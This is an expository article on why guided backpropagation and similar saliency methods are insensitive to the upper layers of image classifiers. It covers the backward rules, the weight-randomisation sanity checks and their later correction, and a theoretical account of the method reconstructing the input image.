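# Why guided backpropagation and similar saliency methods ignore the upper layers of deep networks

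## Saliency maps and three ways to send a signal back through a ReLU

Guided backpropagation is a method for explaining the output of a neural network, most often one that classifies images. It produces a saliency map, an array the size of the input that scores how much each pixel or feature matters to one output of the network. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* to examine a network they had built from convolutions alone. It is still in use. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to electrocardiograms, scoring which parts of the signal matter to a network that detects a disorder of the heart's electrical system. Much of the method's appeal is visual, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists relatively high resolution as the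 main strength of guided backpropagation and its predecessor, DeconvNet.

Many authors class saliency methods as feature attribution. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort such methods by the mathematical choices behind them and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. The most important choice in guided backpropagation is to set the signal's negative values to zero at each ReLU as it travels from the output back to the pixels.

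A saliency map that explains a network's score for "dog" should differ from one that explains its score for "cat". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used guided backpropagation to compute both maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog, and found them nearly identical. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that guided backpropagation maps also change little when random weights replace the trained ones. Both findings concern the upper layers of the network, the ones near the output. The signal starts there and passes through every layer, yet it seems to reach the pixels carrying little information about where it began.

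### A layered classifier and its gradient

A classifier of this kind takes an image as a long list of numbers, the vector $x$, and passes it through $n$ layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights learned in training. It then applies the ReLU, the function max(0, t), which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. With $h_0 = x$ for the input and $W_l$ for the weights of layer $l$, the network computes

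$$h_l = \max(0,\, W_l h_{l-1}) \quad \text{for } l = 1, \dots, n-1, \qquad f(x) = W_n h_{n-1}.$$

Each entry of $h_l$ is the activation of one unit, and a unit is inactive when its activation is zero. The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one score per class, called a logit, and a final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities.

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, fit the same formula, because a convolution is multiplication by a matrix in which most entries are zero and many of the others repeat. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, use this to analyze all such networks together. Real layers also add a constant, called the bias, to each unit. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, leave biases out of the formulas because the backward rules they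 study do not use them. Biases still have an indirect effect, because they help determine which units are active.

The lower layers are those near the input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that units in the second layer of a trained image network respond to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh patterns, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects. Information that distinguishes the classes therefore builds up towards the top, and the last weight matrix turns it into a score for each class.

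The oldest saliency map for such a network is the plain gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. Near any one image, a deep network can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. For colour images, they took the largest absolute derivative among the three channels as each pixel's score. They used logits rather than probabilities, since the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

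The maps carried information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a network trained only on image labels, their top-5 error was 46.4%. The winner, which was not restricted to image labels, had 29.9%.

The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient as a product of matrices. Let $M_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit of layer $l$ and a 0 for every inactive one. This is the forward mask: it blocks the backward signal at units that were inactive in the forward pass, where a small change of the input has no effect on the output. Let $e_k$ be the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of logit $k$ is then

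$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1\, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^T M_{n-1}\, W_n^T e_k .$$

The superscript $T$ marks a transposed matrix, whose rows and columns are exchanged. From right to left, the product starts with $W_n^T e_k$, the row of output weights for class $k$, then applies the forward mask of the highest hidden layer, then that layer's transposed weights, and so on down to the pixels.

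For a given image, the forward masks and all the weight matrices below the last are the same whichever class is explained. The class enters only through the starting vector, the row of $W_n$ at the far right. If a map hardly changes from class to class, this row has hardly any influence on it. Class sensitivity (the degree to which a map changes when a different class is explained for the same input) therefore also measures how much the topmost layer influences the map.

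Gradient maps are known to look noisy. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) showed that some of this noise does not help explain the network's decision. They trained a network on small photographs after filling the same 10-by-10 corner of every image with random pixels. The corner held nothing useful for classification, and accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps still assigned it non-zero scores. Such noise made cleaner maps attractive, and DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both produce them by changing how the signal passes back through the ReLU.

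### The three rules

For a single ReLU, let $y$ be its input in the forward pass, $R$ the backward signal arriving from the layer above, and $T$ the signal that continues downward. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The rules below use a slightly simplified version of the notation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018).

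| Method | Signal passed down | Forward mask | Backward rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $T = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\; R$ | yes | no |
| DeconvNet | $T = \mathbf{1}[R>0]\; R$ | no | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | $T = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R>0]\; R$ | yes | yes |

Backward rectification sets negative values of the backward signal to zero. The true gradient does not include this step. If a unit was active, with $y = 3$, and a signal of −2 arrives from above, the gradient passes −2, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation pass 0. If the unit was inactive, with $y = -3$, and the signal is +2, only DeconvNet passes it on. All three methods pass the signal unchanged when the unit was active and the signal is positive, and all three pass 0 when both $y$ and the signal are negative.

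The three methods differ only in how they handle the ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with the gradient layer by layer and found that both handle convolutions in exactly the same way. Both also handle max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, by sending the signal back to the position that value came from. Nie and colleagues point out that in a purely linear network, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet would both reduce to the gradient.

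Zeiler and Fergus designed DeconvNet to show what pattern in an image activated one chosen unit, not to explain class scores. They set all other activations in that unit's layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. Reversing max pooling requires a record of where the maximum was in each pooling window. These records, called switches, make the result depend on the particular image.

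Springenberg and colleagues judged the methods by how the pictures looked. Their network had no max-pooling and hence no switches, and DeconvNet failed to produce recognisable structure for its higher layers. Adding the forward mask solved the problem, since the pattern of active units also depends on the image and can stand in for the switches. To compare the methods, they added max-pooling to the network after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. They acknowledged that adding the pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, and repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, where guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

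Zeiler and Fergus dropped negative values so that reconstructed activations would be positive like the real ones. Springenberg and colleagues dropped them to exclude neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study, and they acknowledged that the result was an "imputed" gradient rather than a true one.

Published descriptions of these rules sometimes disagree. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, correctly state that DeconvNet zeroes the signal at a ReLU if and only if the signal is negative, regardless of the unit's input on the forward pass. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), however, write in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that DeconvNet sends a signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU was on for the input, which would give it a forward mask that the original procedure does not have.

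It is also easy to mistake guided backpropagation for a gradient map with its negative entries removed at the end. The zeroing happens at each ReLU on the way down, and the weights between the ReLUs keep their signs. In the matrix notation used above, with $r_l$ for the signal at layer $l$ and $[\cdot]^+$ for the removal of negative entries, one step reads

$$r_{l-1} = W_l^T M_l\, [r_l]^+ .$$

Since $W_1^T$ comes last and no ReLU lies below it, the finished map can contain negative values.

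A negative signal at a hidden unit does not necessarily mean that a pixel has a negative influence on the output. An example that Sundararajan and colleagues use to make a different point shows this. Their network has one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$. At $x = 0.5$ the output rises with the input, and the gradient is +1. The gradient is positive because the weights below and above the ReLU are both negative. The weight above makes the signal that arrives at the ReLU −1, so guided backpropagation sets it to zero and the input gets a score of zero.

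Backward rectification also makes the backward pass nonlinear, as Sixt and colleagues note. With the plain gradient, adding two starting vectors adds their maps, and negating a starting vector negates its map, but guided backpropagation doesn't guarantee either property.

### A worked example with four hidden units

A network small enough to compute by hand shows the difference. Its input has two pixels, with values (2, 1), and its one hidden layer has four units, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The units' values before the ReLU are 2, 1, 3 and −2, so their activations are 2, 1, 3 and 0, and the fourth unit is inactive.

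Each of two classes has a logit that is a weighted sum of these activations. Class A has output weights (1, −2, 1, 1), so its logit is 2 − 2 + 3 + 0 = 3. Class B has output weights (−1, 1, 2, 2), so its logit is −2 + 1 + 6 + 0 = 5.

To explain class A, the backward signal starts as (1, −2, 1, 1).

- For the gradient, the forward mask removes the fourth entry and leaves (1, −2, 1, 0). Multiplying each entry by its unit's weights and adding up gives (1, 0) − 2·(0, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, −1).
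- For DeconvNet, backward rectification removes the second entry and leaves (1, 0, 1, 1). The sum is (1, 0) + (1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (1, 1). The inactive fourth unit contributes, although it had no part in the logit.
- For guided backpropagation, both entries go. What remains is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the map is (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1).

The same steps for class B give (1, 3), (0, 3) and (2, 3). We can compare two maps by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine does not depend on overall scale, and neither do most displays of saliency maps. The last two rows of the table are from a second experiment, which flips the sign of every output weight of class A.

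| | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for class A | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Map for class B | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Cosine between A and B | −0.14 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Map for class A, signs reversed | (−2, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Cosine between old and new A | −1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The two classes have nearly perpendicular gradients with respect to the pixels, but their guided backpropagation maps look much alike. The rectification removed the two negative entries that do most to distinguish the classes, which are class A's weight of −2 on the second unit and class B's weight of −1 on the first. It kept the large positive contribution from the third unit, which the classes share.

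The guided map for class A also gives the second pixel a score of +1, though raising that pixel lowers the logit. The gradient for that pixel is −1, which has the correct sign.

Reversing the output weights of class A changes its logit from 3 to −3. Evidence for the class becomes evidence against it, and the gradient reverses exactly, with a cosine of −1. The guided map doesn't reverse, because only the second of the new weights (−1, 2, −1, −1) is positive. The new map is (0, 2), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the old one. Subtracting the new guided map from the old gives the original gradient, (2, 1) − (0, 2) = (2, −1). This always holds with a single hidden layer, but generally fails in deeper networks because the signal is rectified again at each layer.

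These numbers illustrate the rules but are not evidence about real networks. If the output weights had been (1, 0, 0, 0) for class A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for class B, all three methods would have produced the same pair of perpendicular maps. We can only learn how closely real networks resemble the first case by testing them. Nie and colleagues used VGG-16, a network with 16 weight layers trained on ImageNet, to compute maps of a tabby cat for the highest logit and two others picked at random. The gradient map changed greatly from one logit to the next, while the DeconvNet and guided maps stayed almost the same.

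### Other saliency methods

Eight other methods come up repeatedly in the dispute over guided backpropagation. Some compute the ordinary gradient and then process it further, while others replace the rule for sending the signal backward through the network.

- Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding pixel.
- Integrated Gradients, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
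- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several copies of an image with random noise added, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) applies the same averaging to guided backpropagation.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, stops at the last convolutional layer, weights each of its feature maps by the average gradient of the logit over that map, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map of 14 by 14 cells on VGG-16.
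- Guided Grad-CAM enlarges that coarse map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, shares the logit out backward from layer to layer so that the shares in each layer add up to it. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that its basic form equals gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear activations, but a widely used variant passes on positive contributions only.
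- RectGrad, from Kim and colleagues, lets a signal through a ReLU only where the signal times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at zero it amounts to guided backpropagation times input, with negative scores removed at the end.
- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every activation with its value on a reference input and passes back contributions that add up to the resulting difference in the output.

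## What happens to the maps when the weights are randomised

Nie and colleagues changed only the starting vector of the backward signal when they explained a different logit for their tabby cat image. Adebayo and colleagues instead replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps for the same image.

A network's weights hold everything it has learned from its training data. When they are replaced with random numbers, its predictions are no better than chance, so a map that explained its earlier decisions should change. If the map stays the same, it did not depend on what the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a map cannot help debug the network or identify the features it relies on.

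A map that changes with the weights can still be a poor explanation, which is why *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* calls its tests sanity checks. Every saliency method ignores some changes to the network or the data, and the paper argues that a user should reject a method if the task depends on a change that the method ignores. The weight-randomisation test has since become standard under the name Model Parameter Randomisation Test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) calls it "highly recognised", although researchers still dispute how much a failure proves.

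### Randomising from the output down

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the output layer and worked down, randomising each layer in turn while keeping the layers above it randomised. They recomputed the map after each step until no trained weights remained. In independent randomisation, they randomised a single layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others, to find out which layers a map depends on.

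The matrix formula for the gradient shows what the cascade does. Suppose it has reached layer $j$, so that layers $j$ to $n$ are random. The forward pass runs upward, so the activations below layer $j$ are the same as before, and so are their forward masks. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \tilde f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1 \cdots W_{j-1}^T M_{j-1}\; \tilde r ,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the signal that arrives from the randomised layers. The trained lower layers still process it, but what they receive is now random. Guided backpropagation follows the same scheme with backward rectification added at every ReLU. If its map stays the same at this stage, the image and the lower layers determine the map, and the signal from above hardly matters.

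The first step of the cascade randomises only the output weights, so all that changes is the row of weights where the backward pass starts for the explained class. This step therefore tests nearly the same thing as a class sensitivity test.

Independent randomisation is slightly more complicated because randomising a middle layer changes the activations passed to all the layers above it, and therefore their forward masks, even though those layers keep their trained weights.

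Adebayo and colleagues ran their ImageNet tests on Inception v3, a deep convolutional network that gave the correct class one of its five highest scores for 93.9% of the test images. The network consists of blocks with several filters each, and the cascade randomised these blocks in 17 steps. Each step replaced all of a block's filter weights and biases, along with the variables of its batch normalisation, which rescales activations.

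Adebayo and colleagues also trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). One had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The other had only fully connected layers, with 2,500 and 1,500 hidden units. The first classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly, and the second 98.7%. The random weights that replaced the trained ones came from a normal distribution with its extreme values cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

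### Measuring how similar two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four measures, because no single number captures how similar two pictures look to people.

- **Spearman rank correlation with absolute values** drops the signs, ranks all pixels by score in each map and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the orders are unrelated. A pixel that goes from +5 to −5 keeps its rank, so the measure compares only where the large scores are.
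- **Spearman rank correlation without absolute values** keeps the signs, so it also registers whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, moves a small window over both maps and compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. Identical maps score 1.
- **HOG correlation** uses histograms of oriented gradients. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how strongly edges run in each direction within a cell, and correlates these records.

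They used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, since both suit natural images better than digits on a black background.

Comparing real maps with random noise shows what a low score looks like. Over 50 ImageNet images, the average similarity between noise and a map from the gradient, Integrated Gradients or gradient times input was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures. Between two noise images, the highest average was 0.078, on HOG. A score of 0.3 or 0.4 therefore reflects structure that two maps share.

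### Results for each method

The table gives the results as Adebayo and colleagues first published them in 2018. The entry for guided backpropagation under randomised weights later turned out to be partly wrong. The last column covers networks retrained on permuted labels.

| Method | Weights randomised from the output down | Retrained on permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
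| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, but signed rank correlation falls to zero | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change at any stage (later corrected) | Map changes, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |

Guided Grad-CAM, like guided backpropagation, did not change at any stage of the cascade. Randomising single layers led to the same grouping of methods.

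Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail it. But whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve stayed at the top with those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM with windows five pixels wide, which are much narrower than the cells of a Grad-CAM map. Most windows then contain a smooth patch in both maps, even if the highlighted region has moved.

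### Why some maps look stable although their signs are random

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave the most confusing results. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird stayed recognisable after several blocks had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG also showed that the maps still resembled the originals. Yet the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On that measure, the curves for both methods coincided with the plain gradient's, so all three were equally sensitive.

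The cause is multiplication by the image. Gradient times input gives pixel $i$ the score $x_i g_i$, where $x_i$ is the pixel's value and $g_i$ its gradient. Randomising the weights replaces $g_i$ with an unrelated number but leaves $x_i$ unchanged.

A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Take an image in which a share $p$ of the pixels is black, with value zero, and all the others are equally bright. Let the gradients before and after randomisation be completely unrelated, and positive as often as negative. Both maps are zero at every black pixel. In the ranking by absolute value, the black pixels tie for last place in both maps, while the order of the bright pixels is random. For a large image, the rank correlation of the absolute values works out as

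$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2} .$$

The rank correlation between the absolute values of the two maps is 0.86 when half of the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. Both maps show the same digit, even though the two gradients are unrelated. The signed rank correlation is zero for any fraction $p$ of black pixels, because a bright pixel's score in one map doesn't predict its score in the other.

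Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real images, multiplying each one by two different random vectors, and found that the structure of the image dominates the product, especially when much of the image is zero. A peer reviewer of their paper saw the special role of zero as the real problem. On MNIST, zero means no ink, but in a photograph black is a colour like any other, and there is no good reason to give black pixels a score of zero.

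The effect extends beyond digits. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that gradient times input maps for VGG-19, a network with 19 weight layers, showed a bird no matter which single layer was randomised.

This explanation does not apply to guided backpropagation, which never multiplies the signal by the pixel values. If its maps stay the same, the cause must be in the backward pass.

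### Retraining on permuted labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing. In their other main test, Adebayo and colleagues instead trained a network on images whose labels had been shuffled, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They continued until the network predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Because the labels no longer had anything to do with the images, the network could reach this accuracy only by memorising the label of each image. On new images it did no better than chance.

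They then compared its maps for test images with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of a network that reads CT scans. If the explanations stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they would reveal nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

In tests on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the network was trained on shuffled labels. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map from the shuffled-label network might well find it convincing.

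This test is weaker evidence about the upper layers than the cascade. The networks differ in every layer, so a change in the map could come from any of them. The peer reviewer who objected to the role of zero also pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise the image. Some similarity between the maps would then be correct.

### The comparison with an edge detector

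A classical edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without any training or classifier, so its output depends only on the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps from Inception v3 and found them strikingly similar. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that had failed the cascading randomisation test.

Edges around an object look like a good explanation to someone who already knows what the object is. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias, because an edge detector would highlight many of the same pixels and look just as convincing.

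"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" traces the resemblance between saliency maps and the output of an edge detector to convolution, using a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and an output that sums the activations. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which units near the pixel are active. In an even region, neighbouring units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the score.

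A row of six pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 illustrates this. Each unit computes twice one pixel minus the next, using weights that were not chosen to find edges. The five units have the values 1, 1, −3, 5 and 5 before the ReLU, so only the unit at the jump is inactive. The gradient of the summed output is 1, −1, 2 and 1 for the four inner pixels, so it differs from 1 only at the two pixels next to the jump. The backward signal is +1 at every unit, so backward rectification removes nothing and guided backpropagation gives the same map.

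The peer reviewers had doubts about this part of the paper. One objected that a single convolutional layer followed by pooling is in effect an edge detector, so a map of edges might describe it correctly. Another found the maps only somewhat similar to detected edges and noted that a much more complex network could produce a similar picture. Both points are fair. The lower layers of trained image networks respond to edges, as Zeiler and Fergus found, so a faithful map may well contain many of them. The maps' resemblance to detected edges helps explain how a map could be convincing without depending on the upper layers, but only the randomisation results show that it does not depend on them.

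### The error in the code

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation "show[s] no change regardless of model degradation" on every network and dataset they tried, even at the last stage of the cascade, when every weight is random. They also showed two guided maps for an X-ray of a hand from a contest on estimating children's bone age. One map came from a trained network and the other from a network with completely random weights, and the two were virtually indistinguishable.

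A peer reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper thought that it described guided backpropagation incorrectly and asked whether the implementation was correct. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps seemed to match the guided backpropagation maps pixel for pixel. In one example, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a weight of zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps, so its map should also have been zero there, but it was not. It is unclear whether this discrepancy had the same cause as the error found later.

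In May 2019, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues reported in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* that they could not reproduce the result. They wanted to use guided backpropagation to compare ordinary networks with networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. The comparison would have been pointless if the maps did not depend on the weights, so they computed maps for trained and randomly initialised versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two deep networks with shortcut connections between layers. The guided maps differed greatly between the trained and untrained versions.

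This contradicts the claim that guided maps ignore all the weights, but they may still ignore those in the upper layers. Itazuri and colleagues compared networks that differed in every layer, so the lower layers alone could have changed the maps. They also judged the maps by eye.

Sixt and colleagues reported in 2020 that their guided maps did not match the published ones. In a footnote, they confirmed that a bug in the original implementation had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the lower layers were random.

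In November 2020, Adebayo and colleagues revised the paper and added a correction to their code page. They now state that guided backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers but not to all weights, since randomising the lower layers distorts the map. They add that the map looks very similar to the input even when all weights are random, and that the paper's overall findings are unchanged.

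The 2018 paper concluded that some widely used methods are independent of the model's parameters, which is false for guided backpropagation. The pair of X-ray maps is also hard to reconcile with the correction, because a network with completely random weights has random lower layers too. The finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the upper layers still holds. This is a serious problem for explaining why a network assigned one class rather than another, because the upper layers determine the class. It is less of a problem for comparing what the lower layers of two networks respond to, which is roughly how Itazuri and colleagues used the method.

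The cascade in the original test compares each map with the map from the trained network, while the correction's remark about a completely random network compares the map with the image. A map can closely resemble the image both before and after the weights are randomised and still change in its details.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, a position paper from July 2026, still cites the 2018 results for the uncorrected claim that guided backpropagation works as an edge detector independent of model parameters and training data.

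### The replication by Sixt and colleagues

Sixt and colleagues, who found the bug, also repeated the cascade with a different implementation and tested many more methods, using 200 images from the ImageNet validation set. Their main networks were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and they compared maps by SSIM.

With some variants of LRP, randomising the last layer can flip the sign of the entire map while leaving the pattern unchanged. This flip alone would greatly lower the SSIM score, so Sixt and colleagues compared both the new map and its negative with the original and kept the higher score.

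On VGG-16, the methods fell into two groups. In one, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the cascade had randomised the three fully connected layers at the top and reached the convolutional layers. The maps from the other methods changed when the weights were randomised. The same two groups appeared on ResNet-50.

The insensitive group included guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad and the LRP variant that passes on only positive contributions. It also included Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop, which use the same rule, and PatternAttribution, which adjusts the weights with patterns estimated from the data. Of the methods that replace the ordinary backward rule, only DeepLIFT passed.

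A random-logit test measured class sensitivity by comparing the map for the correct class's logit with the map for a randomly chosen logit, leaving the network unchanged. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the insensitive group and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

Even for the sensitive methods, the similarity between maps for different classes is far from zero. This is expected, because the two computations differ only in their starting vector. The insensitive methods stand out because their maps contain almost nothing beyond what they share across classes.

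Sixt and colleagues used the positive-only LRP rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for a picture that contains both animals. The two maps differed very little. They rescaled both maps to values between 0 and 1, subtracted one from the other, and reported a difference of 0.000371 by the L1 norm, which is based on absolute values.

The same methods also fail the random-logit test, which leaves the network's weights intact. This helps answer the objection that a network with randomised upper layers is artificial and that maps for it mean little, because why an intact network scored one class higher than another is an ordinary question.

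Sixt and colleagues also suggest why so few users had noticed the problem. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so users can easily blame the network when a map looks odd. Also, most images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet show objects of a single class. Users rarely ask for a second explanation of such an image, and a map that highlights the only object in it looks right for any class.

### A rerun from 2026

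*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the cascade with newer software and on a newer kind of network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. Some methods retain much of their map even when all weights are random, which agrees with the results of Adebayo and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues.

The published figures are for LRP, a relative of guided backpropagation. One LRP rule tested on the transformer counts positive contributions twice as heavily as negative ones. After randomisation, its map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, in absolute value, and a HOG correlation of 0.469. No other method in the comparison had a higher rank correlation. On VGG-16, the corresponding figures for a variant called LRP-ε were 0.341 and 0.457.

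These numbers are well above what noise would produce, but they probably have more than one cause. LRP-ε is close to gradient times input in networks with ReLUs, so part of its stability may come from multiplying by the image, as it does for Integrated Gradients. The numbers also can't be compared with the SSIM values near 1 from Sixt and colleagues, who used a different measure and tested networks whose lower layers were still trained.

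*Playing the Network Backward* adds a more precise measurement of where the loss occurs. It treats the backward pass as a large set of weighted paths from the output to the input, and each pixel's value in a saliency map as the sum over the paths that end there. The Hellinger distance measures how much two such sets differ, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no path in common. For the gradient and LRP, the distance between the trained and the randomised network jumped at the first randomised layer and stayed near the level of a fully random network.

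A large distance is expected because the paths' weights depend directly on the network's weights. But the distance had almost no relation to the similarity of the maps. Across images, the rank correlation between the two was at most 0.19 in absolute value. Randomising the upper layers changes the paths immediately, but much of that change cancels or averages out when the method adds up the paths for each pixel.

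## The first explanation: guided backpropagation reconstructs the image

The randomisation tests show that guided backpropagation maps keep most of their content when the upper layers change, but not where that content comes from. Nie and colleagues argue that it comes from the image itself, because guided backpropagation recovers part of its input instead of picking out the pixels that matter for a class. They prove a version of this for a small network with random weights and extend it to deep and trained networks with less rigorous arguments.

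### The map in a random network

The small network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. Let $N$ be the number of filters and $m$ the number of weights in each. A filter covers one patch of the image at a time, and $x_j$ stands for the $m$ pixel values in patch $j$. Filter $w_i$ at patch $j$ gives one hidden unit, and $v_{ij}$ is the output weight from that unit to the class under study. The logit is

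$$f = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{ij}\,\max(0,\; w_i \cdot x_j).$$

All weights, in the filters and in the output layer, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

The backward signal for this class starts as the output weights $v_{ij}$. Backward rectification turns them into $\max(0, v_{ij})$, the forward mask removes the inactive units, and each remaining unit adds its filter to the map. At patch $j$ the result is

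$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, v_{ij})\;\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot x_j > 0]\; w_i .$$

The complete map is the sum of all the $g_j$, each placed at the position of its patch. It is therefore a weighted sum of filters, and the class affects only the weights.

With many filters, the sum is close to $N$ times the average of a single term. The output weights and filters are independent, so that average is the product of two simpler averages.

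The average of a rectified output weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,v)] = \frac{1}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_0^\infty v\, e^{-v^2/2c^2}\,dv = \frac{c^2}{c\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,c .$$

Before rectification the average was zero. Rectification makes it positive, and it is the same for every class.

To average the active filters, split each filter into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The filter is active exactly when the part along the patch is positive. The part at right angles has no influence on this and averages to zero. The part along the patch is a normal variable with standard deviation $c$ that counts only when it is positive, so its average is again $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$:

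$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w \cdot x_j>0]\,w\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j\rVert} .$$

Here $\lVert x_j\rVert$ is the length of the patch as a vector. Multiplying the two averages gives

$$g_j \approx \frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\;\frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j\rVert} .$$

The output weights no longer appear in the expression, so the map does not depend on the class. The factor $Nc^2/2\pi$ is the same at every patch and drops out when a program rescales the map for display. If all patches also have the same length, and we ignore the border of the image, the overlapping patches add up to a multiple of the image $x$. Nie and colleagues prove this result in their first theorem, which shows that guided backpropagation approximately returns its input in a random network of this kind with enough filters.

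The current version of the paper acknowledges Leon Sixt, first author of *When Explanations Lie*, for pointing out an error in the proof. The final normalising constant is still inverted, but this doesn't matter because the map is rescaled anyway.

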